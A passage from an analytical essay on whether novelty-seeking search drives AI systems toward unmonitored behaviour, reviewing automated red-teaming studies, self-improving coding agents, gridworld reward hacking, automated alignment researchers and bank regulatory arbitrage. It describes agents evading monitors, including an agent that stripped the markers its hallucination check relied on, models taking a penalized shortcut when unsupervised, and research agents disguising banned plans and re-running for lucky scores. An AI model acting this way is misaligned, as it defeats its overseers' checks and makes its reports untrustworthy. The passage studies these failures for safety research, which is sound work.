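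Earlier attackers learned from success alone and tended to repeat the few test cases that worked. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, added rewards for trying something new. Their attacker maximizes the expected value of

R(y) − β · D(π, π₀) − λ · log π(x) + w₁B₁(x) + w₂B₂(x),

where x is a test case and y is the target's response.

R(y) is the test case's effectiveness, measured as the probability a classifier assigns to the response being toxic. The next term keeps the test cases close to natural language by penalizing the attacker for moving away from a reference model π₀, which is a copy of the attacker from before training. D measures how far the attacker's probabilities π have moved from the copy's.

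The term −λ · log π(x) is an entropy bonus. It is larger when the attacker gave x a low probability, so it rewards the attacker for being unpredictable.

B₁ and B₂ are the novelty rewards. B₁ falls as x shares more short word sequences with earlier test cases, and B₂ falls as x gets closer to them in meaning. A record of all test cases so far serves as the archive. Hong and colleagues gave each novelty reward a weight of 1 and the entropy bonus a weight of 0.01.

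An example with invented numbers shows how the novelty rewards change the ranking, leaving out the penalty and the entropy bonus:

| Test case | Effectiveness | Shared wording | Shared meaning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat of an earlier success | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| New and partly effective | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| New and ineffective | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

An attacker rewarded only for success would favor the repeated test case, but with the novelty rewards, that test case scores lowest, below even the one that failed.

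B₂ also differs from the usual novelty score, which uses only the nearest few behaviours. B₂ adds up the similarity to every earlier test case, which amounts to measuring how far x lies from their average. An empty spot and a crowded one at the same distance get the same score, so the attacker needs B₁ to discourage near copies.

The experiments used models that were small even for the time, and the attacker was a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. In one task, the attacker added a few words to the opening of a film review, and the target model continued the text. The curiosity-driven attacker drew about as many toxic responses as the one trained only to succeed, and its test cases were much more varied. In a second task, where the target models followed instructions, it drew more toxic responses and its test cases were again more varied. Hong and colleagues suggest that effective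 test cases were harder to find in this task, so exploring helped more.

An existing method that rewards variety in the target's responses instead of in the test cases produced less varied test cases, since similar prompts can draw quite different responses.

### Why randomness added little

Hong and colleagues also tested three simpler ways to make a model's output more varied, using the film-review task. The entropy bonus alone slightly increased variety of meaning but did not increase variety of wording. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes word choice more random, helped more, but still much less than the novelty rewards did. A stronger penalty for diverging from the reference model increased variety but reduced effectiveness.

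An entropy bonus rewards an attacker for varying its output, regardless of which test cases it has already found. The attacker can therefore get the bonus by switching between those cases, just as someone who chooses at random among three restaurants each evening is unpredictable but never tries a fourth. A novelty reward, by contrast, shrinks each time a test case recurs.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar result with an attacker about a hundred times larger. The researchers trained one copy without correction, one with an entropy bonus, and one with a newer method that holds randomness steady. The bonus raised the average distance between test cases for the same goal from 0.30 to 0.34 but lowered the success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. A stronger bonus made the text incoherent. The newer method left both figures almost unchanged.

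The researchers read samples and found that the bonus had mostly varied surface features of the test cases, while the attacker still relied on a narrow set of strategies. They conclude that developers would have to reward variety of strategy directly.

### Rewarding a different style

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model write a long list of different goals for the attacker. The attacker then made several attempts at each goal and earned a reward for making each attempt different from the previous ones.

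The researchers wanted the reward to respond to style because the goals already differed. They represented each attempt as a vector, removed the part that varied with the goal, and compared what was left. The reward was 1 minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt. This is a novelty score with a single neighbour and an archive that starts empty for every goal, so an attacker could reuse the same few styles for each goal without losing reward.

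They multiplied the rewards instead of adding them, so a new but useless attempt earned almost nothing. One factor penalized length, because the attacker could otherwise easily appear more diverse by adding arbitrary text. The model in the coin problem had exploited the same weakness by padding its answers.

The researchers trained three attackers with each method against GPT-4 Turbo and averaged the results over ten attempts per goal. Higher diversity figures in the table mean the attempts are less alike.

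| Training | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, one example in the prompt | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity rewards | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Varied goals, single attempt | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Varied goals, overall difference rewarded | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Varied goals, style difference rewarded | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

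The curiosity method's success rate varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 42 points. Beutel and colleagues add that its test cases looked fairly uniform to a human reader, regardless of their measured diversity. Unsurprisingly, their own attackers did best on whichever kind of diversity they were rewarded for.

Superficial variety has remained a problem. *PIPETTE* (2026) studied attacks hidden in the material that AI agents read, and found that attackers could satisfy diversity rewards by rewording a few strategies. Their estimated coverage of unseen attacks levelled off during training. The paper instead proposes rewarding strategies that are missing from a continually updated dictionary. If the dictionary were fixed, repeated strategies would keep counting as new, as they would with a frozen copy of a model.

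### Filling a grid

In quality-diversity methods, researchers specify in advance the kinds of variety to search for. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) arranged test cases in a grid of 154 cells, with 14 categories of harm and 11 styles. They trained four attackers and gave each a share of the styles. At every step an attacker received a target cell, and its reward was the product of three scores: how harmful the response was, how well the response matched the category, and how well the test case matched the style.

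Compared with earlier methods, the share of cells filled improved by 27.63%, and the total harm score of the best test cases in all cells improved by 25.97%. Models assigned the categories, styles and harm scores, so a mislabelled style could fill a cell that the attacker had never reached.

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) used an evolutionary search over a grid of 216 cells, defined by strategy, text format and length. The search filled 36 cells, or 16.7%, and stopped filling new ones after about 20 of its 30 generations. Some of the empty cells may be impossible to fill, since strategy and format partly determine length.

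With one target, every cell that the search filled received the same middling score, so the search had no basis for selecting one test case over another. The target may have been robust, or the judge, which looked for stock refusal phrases, may have been too crude to detect differences between the target's responses.

### Training on success alone

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) observed that an attacker's attacks became less varied under competition, which is supposed to produce novelty even when novelty isn't rewarded. Tava trained the attacker and its target together in three runs, updating the target once for every two attacker updates. The attacker earned 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, with no credit for variety.

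To measure diversity, Tava had the attacker write eight test cases for each of 26 harmful requests. It then divided the average distance between test cases for the same request by the untrained attacker's average, so a value of 1 means training did not change diversity.

After 24 updates of the attacker, diversity had fallen to 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in the three runs. Over the same period, the share of requests on which the first test case succeeded rose by 81, 58 and 77 percentage points. Before falling, diversity rose to 1.41 after one update in the first run and to 1.66 after two in the second. In the third run, it started near 1 and then fell. Early values differ a lot between runs, so these peaks may be partly chance.

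Part of the decline comes from longer test cases, which tend to lie closer together under this measure. When Tava compared test cases of similar length, diversity fell less, to between 0.68 and 0.72. One broad kind of attack grew from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. But in the third run, four kinds still accounted for between 17% and 32% of successes each, and diversity fell just as far, so test cases were also becoming more alike within each kind. A grid that sorted test cases only by kind would not have shown this.

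These runs couldn't show whether competition or the reward caused the narrowing. Tava's follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), separated the two by freezing the target in one run. Another run halved the attacker's learning rate.

| | Target also trained | Target frozen | Target trained, half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
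| Diversity after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Success rate after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

Diversity fell sooner when the target was frozen, and the first two runs ended at about the same level. The reward for success seems to have caused the narrowing, and competition seems to have delayed it by about six updates. The evidence is weak because Tava ran each version only once. The first two versions were identical until the target's first update, but their diversity already differed by 0.16 by then.

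The training method helps explain the narrowing. The attacker writes 16 test cases for a request, and training compares each one's score with the group's average. If four succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so the attacker becomes more likely to write test cases like those four. If all 16 succeed, every weight is zero, and nothing encourages the attacker to look for other ways to succeed.

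In all 72 updates of the three original runs, the successful test cases were also closer together than the full set. In the follow-up, a test case was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if its nearest neighbour in the previous round had succeeded. Rewarding success therefore pulled the attacker toward a few clusters, although Tava did not directly measure how each update changed the probability of particular test cases.

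The pressure that drove the hide-and-seek players to new strategies was weak here. Each update of the target took only about 12 training steps, and in the last four updates of the follow-up, 57–65% of the attacker's test cases still succeeded against the current target. A target that learned faster might have forced the attacker to keep changing strategy.

Attack success and diversity can increase together. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that the more successful trained attackers were also more diverse, although an untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more diverse than those of the best trained attackers.

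### Errors of the judge

The judge is itself a monitor, so its errors affect the search. When it flags a harmless response as harmful, the attacker is rewarded and learns to elicit more like it, whereas a harmful response that the judge misses brings no reward, and training steers the attacker elsewhere. The attacker therefore explores the gaps in the target's safeguards that the judge can detect, along with the judge's false alarms.

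False alarms matter most when the target is hard to attack. Suppose an attacker writes 10,000 test cases and 100 of them draw harmful responses. A judge that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses will record 90 real successes and 198 false ones, so 69% of the recorded successes are errors. If 5,000 of the responses were harmful, the same judge would record 4,500 real successes and 100 false ones, so only about 2% of the recorded successes would be errors.

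Something like the harder case may have happened in Hong and colleagues' most striking result. They ran their attacker against a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained to avoid toxic language, and found 196 prompts that drew responses the classifier labeled toxic. Sixteen people who tried to provoke the model for five minutes each found none. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign of their method's strength.

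But the four example responses in the paper read as harmless. In one, a user asked about becoming a doctor, and the model politely explained that a language model cannot be one. The classifier gave this response a 94% probability of being toxic. The others, about a cook, a child's help to a parent, and college football, are muddled but inoffensive, and scored between 51% and 88%. The people may have failed because they were looking for actually toxic responses. If the attacker wrote about 40,000 test cases, as in the other instruction-following runs, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would account for all 196.

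A novelty reward could make this worse. An attacker rewarded only for success may find one error and repeat it, which a reviewer would soon notice, but an attacker also rewarded for novelty has an incentive to find many different errors. Comparing how many false alarms each attacker produces would test this, but the published comparisons measure only success and diversity.

Mitra measured a judge's errors by checking 50 randomly chosen responses by hand. The judge had misclassified about 12% of them, mostly by scoring evasive responses as refusals, and had never scored a refusal as compliance. The absence of such false alarms is reassuring, but with only 50 responses, their true rate could still be as high as about 6%. A random sample is also weak evidence about the responses that the search selected for their high scores, where false alarms would be concentrated.

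Beutel and colleagues warn that an attacker can succeed by finding weaknesses in the grader instead of the target. They call this an open problem but have not measured it. Their results depend heavily on the choice of grader. Attackers trained over several attempts succeeded 79–86% of the time according to a general moderation classifier, but only 3% of the time according to graders that checked for the specific harm the attackers were supposed to elicit. The attackers had mostly learned to satisfy the general classifier.

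A target that trains against a judge can exploit it too. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their target no reward for answering an English request mostly in another alphabet, because this would have been an easy way to evade the scorer. In Tava's runs, some kinds of test case succeeded more often even against a frozen target. Without a check of the judge's decisions, it is unclear whether these cases exposed a weakness in the target or a bias in the judge.

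### What follows for the three claims

The weak claim holds, since attackers rewarded for novelty repeatedly got past the safeguards of models trained to refuse. The Llama 2 result is doubtful because the attacks may have exploited gaps in the judge rather than in the model's safeguards.

The evidence on the middle claim is mixed. In experiments by Hong and colleagues, adding novelty rewards left the share of successful test cases about the same in one task and raised it in the other. In experiments by Beutel and colleagues, attackers trained on success alone had the highest share, 96%, compared with 69% for the curiosity method and 79% when style differences earned a reward. This second result counts against the middle claim as defined. An attacker rewarded for success is already rewarded for finding gaps in the target's coverage, so a novelty reward can easily divert effort from the gaps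 it has found.

The novelty reward increased the number of different gaps the attackers found. Developers who want to repair the target, or retrain its monitors on the results, will usually prefer an attacker that succeeds 79 times out of 100 in many ways to one that succeeds 96 times in nearly the same way, because the more varied attacks reveal several weaknesses instead of one.

These experiments cannot test the strong claim, which compares covered and uncovered behaviour of equal novelty and reward. In red teaming, a test case that the target refuses does not get the same reward as one that succeeds, unless the judge makes a mistake. The attackers are biased toward uncovered behaviour, but their designers built that bias into the reward for success.

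Red teamers want the search to reach uncovered regions, whereas most developers reward a model for useful work and hope that its safeguards hold. A search guided only by a reward for useful work might stay within coverage, in which case a novelty bonus might raise the uncovered share instead of lowering it. Researchers could test this by training a model on an ordinary task with and without the bonus, using a red-teaming judge to count violations but not to influence the reward.

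## Evidence from open-ended and self-improving AI systems

Coding agents, language models that read, write and run code, are a closer test of the claim than red-teaming attackers because they are rewarded for useful work. Some also improve software, including their own, in runs of a week or more, so their search has time to move far from where it started.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces proof with testing. Each of its agents combines a language model, whose weights never change, with code that contains the agent's prompts, tools and procedure for tackling a task. The agents edit this code but cannot edit the rules of the search.

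The search begins with one simple agent in an archive. In each round, the system picks a parent, favouring agents with high test scores and few offspring. The parent reads records of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code, which produces a new agent. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

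Counting offspring when choosing parents mildly encourages variety. In a simplified version, an agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score divided by one plus its number of offspring. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.1, while one that solves 30% and has none gets 0.3, so the system picks the weaker agent three times as often. But the rule includes no behaviour descriptor or novelty score, so an agent gets the same weight whether its approach is original or nearly identical to others in the archive.

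After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The changes included finer editing tools and a procedure that makes several attempts at a task and picks the best. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents.

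Zhang and colleagues also ran a version without open-ended exploration, which did worse on both benchmarks. It always modified the latest working agent, so one bad change made later improvements harder. A reward-only search would instead have gone back to the best agent so far. The comparison therefore shows that an archive is useful, but part of the benefit may come from being able to undo mistakes.

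These gains look genuine. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, twice as many as the starting agent, and a trick that exploited the SWE-bench tests would probably not have worked on Polyglot. Zhang and colleagues monitored the code changes and found no sign of harmful behaviour in the agents.

### The agent that removed its markers

When Zhang and colleagues gave the same system a different goal, to stop its language model from inventing tool use, the system found a way around its monitor. The model sometimes invented tool use when its input grew long. In one case, it wrote a command to run some tests, followed by made-up output in which all six had passed, without running anything.

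To detect invented tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code write markers into the record whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, it was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three tasks and earned up to 1 point per task for avoiding detected inventions. If it had none, it could earn another point for using tools every time it called the model. The researchers instructed agents to leave the markers alone and hid the code that checked for them.

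Over 150 rounds, one agent reached an average score of 1.67 out of 2 by honest means. Its lineage had improved the logging of tool use and then tried various remedies, such as deleting invented tool calls from the model's text. Another agent reached a perfect 2 after only two modifications, by recording tool use in a different format that left out the markers the check looked for. The model could still invent tool calls, but the check could no longer detect them.

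The earlier calculations treated a monitor's coverage as fixed during the search. Here the agent changed that coverage by altering the record the monitor depended on. A simple test of whether each real tool call left a marker would have exposed the change immediately.

It is much less clear that exploration was responsible. Zhang and colleagues describe this one case without giving a rate, and they did not repeat the experiment without exploration. They mention that such hacking was more frequent when agents could see the checking code, which suggests that knowing about the monitor mattered. The scoring rule also mattered, because an agent's reward depended on the monitor's verdict, so an invention that the monitor missed counted as a success. A search that always built on the highest-scoring agent would also have selected the agent with the perfect score, and it might have abandoned the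 honest agent, which the archive kept.

### Too little exploration in gridworlds

Some of the strongest evidence against the drift argument comes from experiments in which the models explored too little. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid-based games from 2017, so that language models could play them as text. In some of the games, the agent receives an observed reward, while a separate hidden reward measures what the designer wanted.

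In the game Absent Supervisor, a short route to the goal crosses a penalized area. Crossing it always lowers the hidden reward, but it lowers the visible reward only when a supervisor is present. The supervisor acts as a monitor that covers only some games, so the gap between the two rewards measures undetected violations. The table gives averages for four models that were not trained on the game. The maximum for either reward is about 40.

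| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.8 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.5 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 | 12.3 |

All four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. The prompt did not mention the supervisor or the penalty, so their preference is not evidence that they were trying to avoid detection.

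Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning to train four smaller models on the observed reward. Training improved both the observed and hidden rewards but widened the gap between them. Before training, both rewards were around −50 or lower and differed by at most six points. After training, the two smallest models had a much higher observed reward but a hidden reward of about zero. A 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 observed and 10 hidden in two of three runs, and stalled in the third. A 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 observed and 25 hidden, although the researchers lacked the resources to finish training it.

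Çağatan and Zhao attribute the gap to a failure of exploration. A language model can already read the grid, so it heads straight for the goal and finds the shortcut, and training reinforces the shortcut before the model has tried the safe route. They tried several ways to make the models explore more:

- A prompt told the model to value unexplored areas and to question the obvious move. It explored more at first, but settled on the shortcut once it had found it.
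- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two made no difference.
- A small entropy bonus left the result unchanged, and one ten times larger made the model's output incoherent.

Entropy bonuses had failed in a similar way in red teaming. Neither the prompt nor the bonus measures novelty, so these tests don't show whether a novelty reward would have helped.

If this diagnosis is right, a reward-only search can get stuck in an uncovered region that a more exploratory search would leave. The 1,000-cell example included such a case, in which the reward led into a loophole and uniform sampling lowered the uncovered share from 95% to 70%.

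But exploration alone could not have solved Absent Supervisor. When the supervisor is away, the shortcut earns more observed reward than the safe route, so even a model that had tried every route would have a reason to take it. The largest model appears to have learned to take the safe route under supervision and the shortcut otherwise, because its observed reward was close to the maximum, which it could not have reached if it had often been penalized.

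Boat Race, another of the games, has a similar problem. The agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and the designer wants it to complete laps. The two larger models stepped back and forth over one tile, for an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps without any training and earned 48.4 hidden, but only 24.1 observed. Discovering laps would therefore have gained the trained models about two points of the reward they were trained on. (Çağatan and Zhao put the maximum observed reward at about 50, but they estimated it from the original games and had shortened the episodes.)

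The exploration argument works better for Island Navigation, where the observed reward is also the measure of safety. The smaller models did not distinguish water from the goal, since entering either one ends the game, and they lost fewer points by drowning quickly than by wandering. One run of the largest model found the real goal and scored close to the maximum. More exploration would have been safer and better rewarded in this game, whereas in Absent Supervisor the violation earns more reward.

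### Instructions that favour bold change

Asking for exploration had a more lasting effect on a stronger model. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) had Claude Opus 5 improve a program over 15 sessions of up to half an hour each. Only the agent's saved files carried over between sessions.

The researchers varied a short statement of values in the agent's instructions. The "openness" statement told the agent to keep several approaches alive, to "prefer the bold transformation" over a safe adjustment, and to treat nothing as finished. The "conservation" statement asked for the smallest and best-verified step. One control said the agent had no values, and another contained irrelevant text about weather and scenery.

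Liang and colleagues ran each version ten times on each of six tasks and scored the final programs on data the agent had never seen. Openness had the highest average score on five of the six. They measured each version's effect as the chance that one of its runs beats a run without values, minus the chance of the reverse. Across all tasks, the effect was +0.38 for openness, −0.27 for conservation and −0.06 for the irrelevant text. The evidence is weaker on individual tasks, with openness significantly better than no values on only two.

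Tampering with the visible tests would not have raised these scores, so the bolder agents seem to have done better work. The experiment was also well suited to testing whether they broke more rules, because every agent had the same fixed rules, which included never weakening a test in order to pass it and never leaving its workspace. But the main results compare scores, costs and code, and don't count violations. Automatic scans looked for leaked answers only in the files that the agents started from. Comparing the gap between visible and unseen test scores under each statement would be a start, since agents that gamed the visible tests should show a larger gap.

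On one programming-contest problem, the final programs also differed in length, averaging 1,771 lines under openness, 949 with no values and 395 under conservation. Language models that reviewed the code rated the openness programs harder to maintain than the conservation ones, on average. A human reviewer with a fixed amount of time would check longer, more tangled code less thoroughly, so coverage could fall even if the agents broke no more rules than before.

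### Cheating by automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner counted violations. Their agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train small language models out of ten kinds of fault, including deception and sycophancy. The agents tried to raise the models' scores on public safety tests without seeing the questions. Before any training, one monitor read the code of each proposed method and rejected the method if it used test data or copied a stronger model. Another monitor compared the code with the agent's written description.

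Afterwards, another monitor searched the records of the agents' work, including their reasoning, for cheating. It confirmed 39 cases among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Some cases involved more than one type of cheating.

| Type of cheating | Cases | Share of the 39 |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running the same model in the hope of a lucky score | 26 | 67% |
| Copying a test's format in training data while trying to evade the monitor | 10 | 26% |
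| Disguising a banned plan from the reviewer of proposals | 8 | 21% |

One of these methods, a lucky re-run of something that already worked, reached the top three because of its fault. None became the method the researchers reported.

No type of cheating on this list was really new. The monitor's instructions already named imitating a test's format and reporting the best of many runs. They had no separate entry for disguising a plan, but the researchers had foreseen it, since they built a monitor to compare descriptions with code. The instructions also included a category for anything else, so the monitor could have reported an unlisted kind of cheating. But it probably recognizes familiar kinds more easily, so the cases it caught are weak evidence about the ones it may have missed, and the 2.4% figure is best read as a minimum.

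The agents were also under little pressure to be original. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and across all ten faults the variety of methods declined slightly as the search went on. Most of the cheating therefore occurred in searches that optimized for a score, with no reward for novelty.

Two larger runs show how close such a search can come to a monitor's limit. In each run, 12 agents spent a week reducing ten faults at once in a bigger model. The easiest way to make a model look safe is to make it refuse more requests, including harmless ones, so Chen, Wen and Kirchner rejected any version that was clearly more likely than the untrained model to refuse harmless requests. In the run on a 32-billion-parameter model, 69 of the 73 rejected versions failed this check. The best rejected version would have scored 48.0, while the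 best accepted one scored 21.6.

The accepted version barely passed the refusal check, which rejected a version only if the whole confidence interval for its refusal rating lay above 1.024. Its interval ran from 1.024 to 1.071. In the run on a model with 72 billion parameters, the winner passed by 0.001. In both cases the average rating was above the limit, so the winners probably refuse harmless requests slightly more than the untrained models do, though the difference is too small for the check to establish. This resembles the earlier example of strategies on a line, in which a reward-driven search settled just beyond what the monitor would flag.

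### The closest thing to a direct test

None of these four studies both varies novelty pressure alone and counts the violations a monitor misses. The closest is the version of the automated-researcher experiment in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner accepted only proposals rated above 60 out of 100 for surprise. This requirement raised the winning method's novelty rating from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking.

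The researchers scored the winners on the tests that guided the search, then audited them automatically by having a language model invent new situations to provoke the fault. In the audit, the surprising method was far safer than the ordinary one on power seeking. On sycophancy, it was worse than the ordinary one and barely better than no training, even though it had scored higher on the tests.

The sycophancy result fits the drift argument's prediction, because the method looked better where the search was measured and worse elsewhere. The power-seeking result is evidence against the argument, but either result could be chance because there was only one filtered search for each fault. A training method that fails to generalize is also different from an agent that breaks a rule.

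A more direct test would compare how often the agents cheated with and without the filter, but the published comparison does not report those rates. If the cheating rate is 2.4% without the filter and the filter doubles it, researchers would need about 940 records from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The main study averaged about 160 methods per fault.

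Even then, they would count only the cheating that the monitor catches. If the monitor misses more cheating in surprising methods, the filtered agents could cheat more and still appear to cheat less. Planting known cheats in both surprising and ordinary methods would show whether the monitor misses more of them in the surprising ones.

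## Evidence from financial regulation

Banks and taxpayers have looked for gaps in rules for much longer than AI agents have, and economists have studied the results closely. One common result is *regulatory arbitrage*, restructuring an activity so that lighter rules apply while its economic substance stays much the same.

*The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking* (Kane, 2012) describes how banks get around the US limit on deposit insurance, currently $250,000 for each depositor at each bank. A network of more than 3,000 banks splits large deposits into smaller pieces and swaps the pieces among its members, which lets one depositor insure up to $50 million. The limit works like a monitor that checks each account separately but not their total.

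### The regulatory dialectic

Edward Kane, an economist, had been writing about such contests since 1977 under the name *regulatory dialectic*. One cycle goes as follows.

1. Regulators impose a rule that costs firms money or freedom.
2. Firms look for ways to reduce the burden. They may lobby for exceptions or turn to avoidance, which keeps to the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. (Evasion breaks the rule outright.)
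3. Regulators see what firms have done and change the rule, usually after a long delay.
4. The new rule has gaps of its own, and firms start looking for those.

Kane expects this cycle to continue indefinitely, with regulators always lagging. *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation* (Kane, 1981) attributes the lag to bank managers adapting more efficiently, on average, than the agencies that supervise them. When technology and markets change quickly and unpredictably, firms respond sooner than regulators do.

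A hypothetical example shows why speed matters. If firms need one year to find a way around a new rule and regulators need another four to close the gap, the rule works 20% of the time. If better technology cuts the firms' search to three months and regulators still need four years, the rule works only about 6% of the time.

To explain banking in the 1960s and 1970s, Kane hypothesized that financial firms adapt faster than their regulators. Kane (1991), in *Regulatory Competition and the “Generic” Financial-Services Firm*, gives a reason to expect this. Private managers risk a takeover if they fall behind, while officials feel similar pressure mainly during crises and around elections. Delay can also make a regulatory gap permanent, because authorities are reluctant to ban a practice that many firms have adopted.

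In *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008), the economist Charles Goodhart describes a related difficulty. A rule that has a real effect puts the firms it covers at a disadvantage to those just outside it, so business moves outside. A stricter rule increases the disadvantage and therefore the incentive to move.

A costly rule burdens everyone inside the regulatory boundary, including firms that do no harm, whereas removing detected violations affects only what a monitor flags. Some of the business that moves outside the boundary may be harmless, so the amount that moves is a poor measure of the danger.

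### Conduits before the 2007 crisis

*Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) describes how large banks used companies called *conduits* for regulatory arbitrage on a huge scale before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. A bank set up a conduit to buy loans and securities that would take three to five years to pay off. The conduit raised the money by selling *commercial paper*, debt usually due within 30 days, and it sold new paper to repay the old. The main buyers were money market funds, which wanted safe investments, so the bank guaranteed repayment.

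Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with *capital*, money from shareholders that absorbs losses first. The requirement was about 8% for an ordinary loan, but for a loan in a conduit it depended on how the bank had worded its guarantee. A *credit guarantee* obliged the bank to repay investors whatever happened to the conduit's assets, while a *liquidity guarantee* obliged it to repay them only if the assets were not in default. US regulators treated a liquidity guarantee as protection against a temporary shortage of cash and required little or no capital for it.

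| How a US bank held $100 of loans | Capital required before July 2004 | Capital required afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| On its own balance sheet | $8 | $8 |
| In a conduit with a credit guarantee | $8 | $8 |
| In a conduit with a liquidity guarantee | $0 | $0.80 |

A liquidity guarantee formally left investors with the risk of default, but banks defined default by a slow-moving measure, such as the share of borrowers who were behind on their payments. Half of the outstanding paper had a maturity of 28 days or less. If investors heard bad news, they could decline to buy more paper, and the bank had to repay them in full before the assets officially defaulted, so the bank kept nearly all the risk.

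Under the 2004 rule, a bank with $8 of capital could support $100 of loans on its balance sheet or $1,000 of loans in a conduit. If the loans lost 5% of their value, the bank would lose $5 in the first case and $50 in the second, more than six times its capital.

The arrangement made financial sense only because of the lower capital requirement. Acharya and colleagues estimated that funding $100 of loans with the usual 8% capital cost a bank about 40 cents a year more than funding them entirely with short-term debt. The few banks that reported their income from conduits earned about 10 cents per $100. If the usual requirement had applied to conduits, these banks would have lost about 30 cents per $100, which would probably have discouraged banks from setting up conduits at all.

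### How banks kept the gap open

The history of the conduits follows Kane's cycle closely. Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, had hidden its debts in similar structures. The board that sets US accounting standards began a review, and the conduit market stopped growing. In 2003 the board told banks to put conduits back on their balance sheets.

This threatened the banks because they also had to pass a second test, which compared capital with total assets. But a bank could keep a conduit off its balance sheet if somebody else took on the conduit's expected loss, meaning the probability of default times the resulting loss. Past defaults had been so rare that the expected loss came to about 10 cents per $100 of assets. Banks sold this small exposure to outsiders and kept the risk of a large loss. Citibank restructured two conduits that had issued $93 billion of paper, and left less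 than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

In July 2004, the bank regulators permanently exempted conduit assets from the main capital calculation and set the reduced charge at one tenth. The market then grew from about $650 billion at the start of 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007.

On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage-backed securities. Investors became wary of asset-backed commercial paper, and by December the market had shrunk to $833 billion. Acharya and colleagues found that investors holding 97.5% of the paper got all their money back, including everyone with a credit or liquidity guarantee. The losses fell mostly on the banks and other companies that had set up the conduits that issued the paper. If the assets lost 5% of their value, these sponsors lost about $68 billion and outside investors less than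 $2 billion. If the assets lost 15%, the figures were $204 billion and $5 billion. These are rough estimates, because nobody had published the actual loss rates.

A few banks had guaranteed far more than they could pay. Sachsen Landesbank, a German bank with $1.3 billion of capital, had sponsored $12.5 billion of paper. It needed a bailout eight days after the BNP Paribas announcement.

### Whether the capital rule was the cause

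The timing of the growth is weak evidence that the rule caused it, because a housing boom happened in the same years. The comparison between countries is stronger evidence. Spain and Portugal required banks to hold as much capital for loans in conduits as for loans on the balance sheet, and their banks sponsored no conduits.

Acharya and colleagues also compared banks in the United States and Europe that had more than $50 billion in assets. Banks with less equity relative to total assets sponsored more paper with liquidity guarantees. A ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with a reduction in such paper equal to 10.4% of the bank's equity, compared with an average holding of such paper equal to 25.2% of equity. They found no such relationship for credit guarantees, which exposed banks to much the same risk but saved no capital. If banks had wanted conduits simply as investments,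 the two kinds of guarantee should have shown similar patterns.

Regulators relied on the ratio of capital to assets weighted by their official riskiness. This ratio was not significantly related to either kind of guarantee, as one would expect if banks used conduits to keep it steady while their real safety margin shrank. In Eicher's simulation, test scores similarly failed to reflect harm.

In 2003 the credit-rating agency Moody's openly described conduits as a way to finance customers without holding additional capital. Regulators knew about the structure a year later when they chose to keep conduits exempt from the capital rule. An AI developer could similarly leave a known weakness in a monitor because it decides the weakness is too costly to fix.

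### Separating regulation from technology

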